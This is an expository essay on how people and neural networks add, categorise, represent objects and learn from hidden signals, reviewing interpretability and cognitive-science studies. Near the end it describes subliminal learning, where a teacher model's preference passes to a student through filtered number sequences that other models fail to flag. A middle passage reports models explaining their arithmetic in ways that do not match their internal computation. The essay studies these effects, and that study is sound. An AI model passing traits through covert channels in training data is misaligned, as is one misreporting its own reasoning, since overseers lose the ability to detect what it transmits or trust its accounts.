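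None of these studies has settled the question. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still lists heuristics, symbolic patterns, parallel paths and geometric representations as competing explanations.

### What goes wrong in long sums

A model's errors give some independent evidence about how it adds. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) notes that a model with a true addition algorithm should add any numbers correctly. It cites models that did well on ordinary sums but poorly with unfamiliar symbols, or that gave different answers to A + B and B + A.

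In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial models to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model became less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and even that version sometimes made mistakes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

When the models added without code, two kinds of error accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One was misaligning the columns, as if one number had extra zeros. This seems to come partly from how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, and the model did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

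In the second kind, the model carried when a column came to 9 or failed to carry when it came to 10. These errors looked like independent accidents. If the chance of a mistake at each such column is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

In a random sum, about 19% of the columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 such columns. If *p* is 1%, the model would get all of them right about 83% of the time.

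A person adding from right to left has no special difficulty with columns that sum to 9 or 10, because they know the exact carry before they start the next column. A model writes each digit of the answer before the digits to its right. If it uses only a rough estimate of the later columns to determine the carry, these borderline columns should be the hardest. That fits the errors, though nobody has traced the mechanism in these models.

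### Explaining an answer afterwards

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer it gave in that conversation and found the same two paths as before. The reply was right that the model had used 6 + 9, but they found no carrying step.

They explain that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Its explanations imitate those in the training text, which describe the method taught in school. The features that do the adding came from weight updates, and no text describes them.

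People can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common theories about why someone would do such a thing. Lindsey and colleagues say something similar about the model.

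But people's reports about arithmetic are often more accurate than their reports about stockings. The psychologist Robert Siegler asked young children after each sum how they had solved it, and the time they took supported their answers. It depended on how far they would have had to count up from the larger number much more when they said they had counted that way than when they said they had done something else.

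People can't always say how they reached an answer. Siegler and Elsbeth Stern (1998) gave children problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation. Most of the children began answering too fast to have calculated, and only later could say that they were using a shortcut. People seem to report deliberate steps better than quick processes. Claude's one-word answer to 36 + 59 involves no deliberate steps to report, so it is unfair to compare it with someone who carries the one on paper.

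### People also estimate and remember

People add in several ways, so it is too simple to contrast a person who carries with a model that combines clues. The children Siegler studied might remember an answer, count, or turn a sum into an easier one, and the same child might use different methods for the same problem on different days. An adult may well solve 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1, without carrying.

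People also seem to have separate ways of calculating exactly and estimating. Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues (1999) taught people who spoke Russian and English new sums in one of those languages. The participants were slower in the other language when choosing the exact answer, but about equally fast in both when choosing the closest approximation. Brain scans showed that exact sums relied more on areas involved in language, and estimates more on areas involved in judging quantity.

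This looks like Claude's two paths, one recalling a fact about 6 and 9 and the other roughly estimating the size of the sum. However, Dehaene's volunteers did exact and approximate sums as separate tasks, while Claude combines both kinds of information in every answer. Researchers also can't replace "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" in a person's head, so we don't know whether people who say they carried the 1 actually used something like Claude's parallel paths.

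The difference may also shrink when a model writes out its working. Once it has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it can read the carry from its context instead of estimating it. It could then follow the school method in writing while getting each small sum from its internal features, much as a child writes down carries and remembers that 6 + 9 is 15. Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nikankin and colleagues, and Lindsey and colleagues all traced answers that the model gave immediately, so their results don't show what happens when it writes out the steps. Those steps may not be a true record of how the model got its answer, since Lindsey and colleagues found other problems where a model's written reasoning did not match its internal computation. A researcher could test whether the model uses the written carry by changing it from 1 to 0 and seeing whether the next digit falls by one.

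## Everyday categories: how people and models group things

Nearly everyone agrees that robins and penguins are both birds, but people rate a robin as a much better example of one. Psychologists call this typicality. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch measured it by asking people to rate how well items fit their categories, and found that an orange is a very typical fruit and a squash a poor example. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg showed in 1978 that membership itself is a matter of degree. A definition such as "has feathers and lays eggs" doesn't capture these differences of degree, because a penguin meets it as fully as a robin does.

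### Choosing the odd one out

Typicality ratings require the researcher to name a category first. To find out how people group things without being given categories, psychologists show them three objects and ask which is least like the other two. In an example from *VICE* (2022), a person shown a suit, a flamingo and a car might pick the flamingo because the other two are man-made.

Whether people group two objects together can depend on the third object shown with them. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. They may go together as food when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine.

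Most of the studies below use a collection of 1,854 everyday objects called THINGS. The number of possible threesomes is

(1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.06 billion

Some 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices, which cover about 0.44% of them. To fill in the rest, researchers fit a statistical model that describes each object by a few dozen numbers, or dimensions. The similarity *s* of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, and the probability that people pair objects *i* and *j*, leaving out *k*, is

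P(i and j) = e^s(i,j) ÷ [e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k)]

Suppose one dimension is 1 for the suit, 2 for the car and 0 for the flamingo, and the three objects have nothing else in common. The suit and the car then have a similarity of 2, and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, so the predicted probability of leaving out the flamingo is e² ÷ (e² + 1 + 1), or about 79%.

The fitting procedure allows no negative numbers and favours zeros, so only a few dimensions matter for each object. People then look at the objects with the highest values on each dimension and give it a name, such as "animal-related" or "round".

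No method can predict every choice, because people disagree about many sets of three. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, by giving the same sets to many people. For the human data, it is about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Agreement on categories, less on typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with the ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories that Rosch, McCloskey and Glucksberg had collected. They used embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words. Some came from the input layer, where a word has the same embedding in every sentence, and others from later layers, after the model had read a sentence such as "This is a robin." They could not include commercial models such as GPT-5 or Claude because they had no access to those models' embeddings.

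The researchers first used k-means, a standard clustering procedure, to sort the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored how well the clusters matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the models beat chance, and their best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The paper also gives an average of about 0.45 for the input layer, but its appendix lists no input-layer score above 0.3, so the average is doubtful.

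In one model, OLMo-7B, the researchers could follow the match through training. Most of it appeared in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

To test typicality, they measured the cosine similarity between each item's embedding and that of its category name, which is high when the two embeddings point in similar directions. If a model's embeddings reflected typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The table shows the correlation between the cosine similarity ranking, computed from input-layer embeddings, and the human ranking in each of the three original studies. Word2Vec is an older method that gives each word a single embedding based on the words that appear near it.

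| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Later layers did not match human typicality ratings any better. BERT's correlation with Rosch's 1973 ratings fell from 0.38 to −0.12 in the layer where its clusters best matched human categories. So the embeddings that best separate birds from furniture are a poor guide to which birds people consider typical.

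### A formula for compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues then asked why people and models might differ. A category saves effort by letting us treat many things as one, but it also discards the differences between them. They put both costs into one formula:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. With *N* items in groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, it is

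complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) × Σ nᵢ log₂ nᵢ

Complexity is zero when everything is in one group and highest when every item has its own. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. The number β sets how much distortion counts relative to complexity, and the researchers set it to 1. A lower L means a better trade-off between complexity and distortion.

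Suppose a model's embeddings were single numbers, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 8 and seal at 9. These are four ways to group them:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 16.25 | 16.25 |
| Each on its own | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; seal | 0.81 | 9.5 | 10.31 |

The third grouping has the lowest L, but the last one is the human category "bird".

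Shani and colleagues found that clusters from the models' embeddings had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters they tested. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because those categories support flexible reasoning.

The result doesn't support that conclusion. Distortion is a distance between embeddings, and k-means works by reducing that distance, so its clusters were almost bound to score better than the human categories, however people or models group things. In the example, k-means would put the penguin with the seal because their embeddings are close together, and the human category would score badly because it follows a different arrangement. A useful control would build a space from people's own odd-one-out choices and run k-means on that. If those clusters also scored better than the named categories, the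 difference would come from the clustering procedure.

Shani and colleagues also report that L had no reliable relation to a model's score on a general knowledge test. They take this as a sign that compression and capability are separate. It could equally mean that L measures little that matters to how a model works.

### Does an embedding show what a model knows?

The typicality result is sounder than the compression result, but it concerns only one measurement of the embeddings. Cosine similarity uses all the numbers in an embedding together. If a few of them encoded typicality and thousands encoded spelling, grammar and subject matter, the cosine would hardly reflect typicality, though a probe might find it easily. A large model can also work out information in later layers that the input layer doesn't contain. Shani and colleagues did not ask any model whether a robin is a better example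 of a bird than a penguin, so a low correlation doesn't show that the model lacks this knowledge. They describe their measures as "one lens among many".

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches directly in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They asked models to choose the odd one out and also calculated choices from cosine distances. For Qwen2-VL, which takes in images, similarities based on its answers correlated with human similarities at 0.70, and those based on cosine distances at 0.42. For Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The gap for Qwen2-VL may be large partly because the cosine figure came only from the part that processes images, while the answers came from the whole model.

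Asking a language model how similar things are can give different results depending on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) collected similarities from lists of an object's features, odd-one-out choices and direct ratings of pairs. The three methods gave much the same arrangement of objects in people, but not in the language model. Similarities from the model's feature lists accounted for 78% to 89% of the variation in the human data, but those from its pair ratings accounted for only 14% to 51%. A researcher who used just one of these tasks could have reported either close agreement with people or very little. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may be more consistent.

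### Dimensions from millions of model choices

In their main experiment, Du and colleagues had two models repeat the 4.7 million human trials. GPT-3.5 read the name and a short description of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs, as the human participants had. They then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices, to match the 66 that earlier work had found for people.

Most of the dimensions were easy to label (60 of GPT-3.5's, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of the human ones). Many of the models' dimensions also matched a human one, with a correlation above 0.4 for 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's. All three sets included dimensions for animals, food and technology.

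The dimensions also reflected categories that nobody had asked the models to use. A simple program assigned each object to whichever of 18 categories had the nearest average on these dimensions. It was right for 83.4% of objects using GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78.3% using Gemini's and 87.1% using the human ones, compared with about 10% by chance.

People and models differed mostly in how they grouped things by appearance. People had separate dimensions for white, red, black and tubular objects that the models lacked. The models divided categories more finely, with dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock. In one set of three objects, people chose by the colour red, while the language model grouped the objects that protect something.

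In many trials, GPT-3.5 could hardly have taken colour into account, because a general description of an object need not mention the colour of the one in the photograph. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the particular image brought its choices closer to people's. The missing dimensions therefore don't show that a language model knows nothing about colour. When Griffiths and colleagues asked GPT models to judge the similarity of colours, sounds and other sensations, the models' answers reproduced well-known human patterns such as the colour wheel.

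Each set of dimensions in the paper was used to predict new choices by the same system it was fitted to, and it predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices, 63.4% of Gemini's and 64.1% of people's. These percentages show that a few dozen dimensions summarise each system well, but they don't measure how often a model agrees with a person.

### Image networks and visual properties

People's choices look strongly visual compared with GPT-3.5's, but not compared with those of a network trained on pictures. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) studied VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they compared its internal activity for the images in each of 20 million sets of three, and treated the image least similar to the other two as its choice.

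The analysis produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two experts judged whether each dimension reflected appearance, such as "round" or "green", or meaning, such as "food-related", without knowing whether it came from the network or from people. The human dimensions mainly reflected meaning, while most of the network's reflected appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks had the same bias toward appearance. The bias was weaker in CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions.

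The two experts gave the same label 82% of the time, so the broad contrast is fairly reliable. But the distinction between appearance and meaning isn't always clear. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), labels based on language models' descriptions of 1,059 dimensions agreed with the majority of human raters only 52% of the time.

Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in detail. On the "animal" dimension, Mahner and colleagues found that some animals scored high for people but very low for the network. The network also gave high scores to cages and mesh, perhaps because they often appear in photographs of animals. If so, the network had learned a real regularity in its training images that people disregard when they judge whether something is an animal.

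The researchers then removed one dimension at a time from the fitted description and recalculated the probability of each choice to see which dimension mattered most. People and the network often made the same choice for different reasons. Because the researchers changed only the fitted description and not the network itself, the analysis gives a plausible account of why the network's activity groups the images as it does, but doesn't test that account directly.

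The next table shows how well different systems predict human similarity judgements. The second row comes from *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, which trained an image model on the human choices.

| Basis of the prediction | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions fitted to people's other choices | 64.1% of choices | Ceiling of 67.2% |
| Image model trained on human choices | 61.7% of choices | Ceiling of 66.67% |
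| Qwen2-VL's answers | Correlation of 0.70 | 49% of the variation |
| VGG-16's internal activity | Correlation of 0.55 | 30% of the variation |
| Llama 3.1 8B's answers | Correlation of 0.51 | 26% of the variation |

The correlations for Qwen2-VL and Llama cover only 48 objects, so the ranking of the last three rows is approximate. The second row shows that an image model can represent something close to the human arrangement when its training rewards it, which suggests that the visual bias isn't fixed.

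A more controlled comparison points the same way. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space of perceived similarities* reports that networks trained to predict language-model embeddings matched human similarity judgements better than networks trained to name categories. Both kinds of network used the same design, images and random seeds, and differed only in their training objective. Category labels teach a network to tell a robin from a chair and from a penguin, but not that the robin is more like the penguin.

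### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that all capable models are coming to represent the world in the same way, whatever they learned from. They reason that images and text are both partial records of one underlying reality, and that models trained on either are converging on a statistical model of it. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

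To compare two models, they check whether each places the same items close together. For image *i*, let A be its *k* nearest neighbours according to one model and B its *k* nearest according to the other. The score is

alignment = average over all items of (number of items in both A and B) ÷ k

To compare a vision model with a language model, they used images from Wikipedia and their captions. Suppose two of the five images nearest to a photograph of a robin in the vision model have captions that are also among the five nearest to the robin's caption in the language model. The overlap is then 2/5, or 0.4. The measure uses only which items are neighbours, so it doesn't require translating between the two models' numbers.

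Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely, although they were trained only on words. Huh and colleagues explain this by arguing that hard problems have few solutions, since fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for one. They add that larger models can represent more of the possible solutions and are more likely to reach the best one.

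They accept that a system that learns by touch and one that learns by sight might never reach the same representation, because touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour. The language models that lacked human colour dimensions may be a similar case.

Critics have questioned the measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues challenge the evidence on technical grounds. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) puts their point, some of the similarity may be spurious, because there are more ways for larger models to match by accident. One way this can happen is through choosing among many comparisons. If two unrelated layers have a 5% chance of passing some threshold by luck, the chance that at least one of *n* independent comparisons passes is

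1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is 40% for ten comparisons and over 99% for a hundred. A researcher can estimate the effect by pairing images with the wrong captions and measuring the best score that results.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. That would make the finding much narrower than the hypothesis, because two models could both place sparrows closest to robins and still differ in where they place birds as a whole relative to mammals or aircraft.

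Other objections concern what the models supposedly converge on. Huh and colleagues describe a representation in which the similarity of two events reflects their pointwise mutual information, the measure of association introduced earlier for word pairs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different sources align but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that representations can't converge on the probability distribution behind the data because that distribution isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises an older philosophical problem. If a unit is active for robins and sometimes for dead leaves, its activity correlates with both "robin" and "robin or leaf", so correlation alone can't determine which it represents. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task.

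Larger models could become more like one another without becoming more like people. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a vision model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements. Training data and the training objective mattered much more. Models represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects, which people group by social role more than by appearance. These results count against expecting scale alone to produce human categories, at least in vision models of that period.

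### Teaching a program's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn patterns that a model had found and people had missed. They used AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without human guidance.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, a combination of numbers that is high in some positions and low in others. To find candidates, they looked for directions that separated the activity along AlphaZero's preferred lines of play from the activity along worse alternatives. They kept a concept only if a second network improved after training on example positions, which showed that the concept could be taught, and if the concept contained something that human games did not already express.

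Four top grandmasters tried positions that strongly represented these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions. All four then did better on new positions than they had on the first ones.

This evidence is encouraging but weak because there were only four players. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would improve one time in 16. Practicing unusual puzzles might also help, whatever concept the puzzles teach. A larger study could compare players who see AlphaZero's choices with players who spend the same time on other difficult positions.

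Still, the experiment distinguishes whether people have found a pattern from whether they can learn it. Human players learn largely from other people's games, so they may rarely see the positions in which a new idea pays off. AlphaZero's games against itself supplied such positions, and the researchers showed the grandmasters the clearest ones. A soft bias may therefore keep people from finding a rule that they can learn from well-chosen examples. But the researchers had already discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another network, so we can't infer from the grandmasters' success how much of what AlphaZero learned people would be unable to learn.

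## Signals in training data that people cannot see

The grandmasters could learn AlphaZero's ideas once researchers showed them the right positions. Neural networks also learn from signals that people don't notice even when they examine the data. Researchers first studied these signals in image classifiers and more recently in text that one language model writes and another learns from.

### Small changes that fool an image classifier

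In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a photograph could alter a neural network's answer. The network might switch from "bear" to "truck" while people still see a bear. A program makes these images, called adversarial examples, by calculating how each pixel affects the network's answer and shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that favours a wrong answer.

Many researchers treated adversarial examples as flaws in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they often exploit real patterns in the photographs. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, such as how furry it looks. Suppose the label *y* is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and each feature is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then a feature is

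useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero

robust if the average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) is also above zero

Here δ is any change to the image within a fixed limit, such as a few levels of brightness per pixel. Suppose two features both equal 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, so both averages are 1. If δ can shift the first feature by up to 0.1 and the second by up to 3, the worst-case averages are 0.9 and −2, so only the first feature is robust, though both are useful.

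Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps predict the label, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint pattern of pixels that predicts the label equally well.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful by building a training set in which almost no other features were useful. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they picked a target category, altered the pixels slightly until a trained network chose that category, and changed the label to match. To people, a typical result looked like a photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat".

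They then trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They picked each target at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, under which every dog might become a "cat". They did the same with part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
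|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was lower with the fixed rule than with random targets, but the fixed-rule result is more convincing. With random targets, the alterations may have added faint traces of features that people can see, and Gabriel Goh found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. With the fixed rule, the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong category, so a network that learned what a person would learn from these pictures, that dog-shaped things are called cats, would get ordinary photographs wrong.

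Different networks also tend to find the same signals. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these pictures.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran made some that fooled one network, but other networks learned nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the wider claim, arguing that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

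*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, networks and people use some of the same evidence, but networks give far more weight to details that a tiny change can disrupt.

### Texture and shape

People can see texture perfectly well, but they rarely rely on it to recognise an object. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers scored people and networks by

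shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, scored 22.1%. VGG-16, whose similarity judgements also leaned towards appearance, scored 17.2%.

ImageNet poses the "dax" problem with photographs, because they fit both a rule about shape and a rule about texture. The cat with elephant skin corresponds to the red square. Texture alone is enough to classify many ImageNet pictures. A network that could use only patches nine pixels wide had the right category among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training pictures in the styles of random paintings, texture no longer predicted the category, and ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn either rule, depending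 on the data.

Some later models match people on this test. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti when these image generators are used as classifiers. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that the wording of a prompt can change how much chatbots that take in images rely on shape or texture, and that neutral prompts often give results close to those of prompts that ask about shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose training images changed in sharpness, contrast and colour as a growing child's vision does, and claims the strongest reliance on shape reported so far. However, the standard image networks in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still favoured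 texture, and adding guidance from language during training made them rely more on shape.

Problems with the test make these scores hard to compare. A model that gives 80 shape answers and 20 texture answers to 100 images has a shape bias of 80%, but so does a model that gives 8 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 90 wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) criticises the ratio for hiding such differences and adds that people and models struggle to recognise many of the images. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background of the test images raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that a network represents shape better.

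Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture or colour separately instead of setting these cues against each other. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. What earlier work called a texture bias may therefore be largely a preference for small regions of an image over its overall outline.

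### Whether people respond to the same signals

If non-robust features are real patterns in photographs, people might respond to them slightly without noticing. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". For each pattern, people chose which of two labels they thought the network had given. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

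People may have succeeded by using simple clues, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a harder test in which people chose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People still favoured the first choice for 71% of the patterns. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement varied widely from person to person and image to image, and fell nearly to chance after controlling for the choice of images and labels. It attributes most of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

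These patterns were also easy to see, unlike the tiny changes that made adversarial examples famous. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested much smaller changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of a photograph, each altered to push networks towards a different category. For example, both copies might show an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". With no time limit, people chose which copy looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, more like a truck.

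When each pixel changed by at most 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the copy that the alteration favoured on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the alterations chose it on 85.3%. The human effect is tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes. Poor image quality can't easily explain it, because people tended to choose different copies when the question changed.

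Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistics of natural images. The experiment supports this, but people's choices differed from chance by only two percentage points, a much smaller effect than a network mistaking a bear for a truck. In these cases, people seem to be only weakly sensitive to a signal that networks use heavily.

### Number sequences that carry a preference

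In a 2025 preprint, since published, Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one language model acquires another's preferences from text that has no apparent connection with them.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the original design closely. They tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, leaving out the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count how often the answers mention cats.

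The student sometimes names the teacher's animal far more often than it did before. In one experiment, the student initially answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the best settings under the model's usual instructions. Preferences did not always transfer, and there was no effect for "dolphin".

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B it appeared for only a few of the animals they tried. It also appeared when the teacher had acquired the trait through fine-tuning instead of instructions, and when the student was trained on computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

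Several controls make it unlikely that the numbers contain a hidden reference to the animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to look for the trait in the data, and also gave the data to a model in its prompt, but neither method identified the trait. Shuffling the numbers within the answers eliminated the effect, so the effect depends on more than how often each number appears. Because fine-tuning on any numbers might disturb a model's answers, students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference serve as a further control.

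Models did better on the invented celebrities when the facts were in the prompt than after fine-tuning. With these hidden signals, however, fine-tuning transfers something that the model can't work out from the same text in its context.

The effect also mostly fails when the teacher and student come from different base models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes it as most consistent when both come from the same base model. This suggests that the numbers don't hold an ordinary pattern that means "cats", since any capable model should be able to learn such a pattern.

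### Why imitation can copy more than the numbers

A short calculation shows how a shared starting point could matter. Let θ₀ be the list of weights that the teacher and student both start with. Training has moved the teacher's weights by Δ, to θ₀ + Δ. For a given set of prompts, let f(θ) be the list of outputs that a model with weights θ produces, and let J be the derivative of those outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs are approximately

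f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + JΔ

The student learns to imitate the teacher by lowering the squared difference between their outputs:

loss = ½ ‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + Δ)‖²

At the start, the student's outputs are f(θ₀), so they differ from the teacher's by −JΔ, and the gradient of the loss is −JᵀJΔ. One training step of size η in the opposite direction moves the student's weights by

ηJᵀJΔ

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ. Leaving out η, which is positive, the result is

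Δ · JᵀJΔ = (JΔ) · (JΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change. The squared length is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect, to a first approximation, on the outputs the student imitates. The calculation holds even if the prompts are unrelated to what the teacher learned.

Suppose the model has only two weights, the teacher moved by Δ = (3, 1), and the prompts about numbers have a single output with J = (1, 2). Then JΔ is 5 and the student moves in the direction (5, 10). The inner product with Δ is 15 + 10 = 25, which is 5². If J is (1, −4) instead, JΔ is −1 and the student moves in the direction (−1, 4). The inner product is still positive (1), but the first weight has moved the opposite way from the teacher's. The guarantee applies only to the change as a whole, so a student could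 move in its teacher's direction overall and still move away from one of the teacher's traits.

The guarantee is more specific if the teacher took one small gradient descent step on some loss *L*, such as the loss on texts about loving owls. Then Δ points in the direction that lowers *L* fastest, so, to the same approximation, the student's first step can't raise *L*. That step lowers *L* whenever JΔ isn't zero, even though the student wasn't trained on any text about owls.

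### Why the signal depends on shared weights

Now suppose that the student starts from different weights, θ₁, and its outputs there have the derivative K. Its first step is

ηKᵀ[f(θ₀) − f(θ₁) + JΔ]

The difference f(θ₀) − f(θ₁) is how the two models differed before anyone changed the teacher, so it is unrelated to the trait, and it may be much larger than JΔ. Even for the part of the step that comes from the trait, the inner product with Δ is (KΔ) · (JΔ), which can be negative. If the models have different designs, they may not have corresponding weights.

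The teacher's change therefore affects its numbers in a way that depends on how its weights connect owls with numbers. A student with the same weights has the same connections, so training it to reproduce the numbers can also change its preference for owls. Another model connects owls and numbers differently, so the same training may not affect its preference for owls at all.

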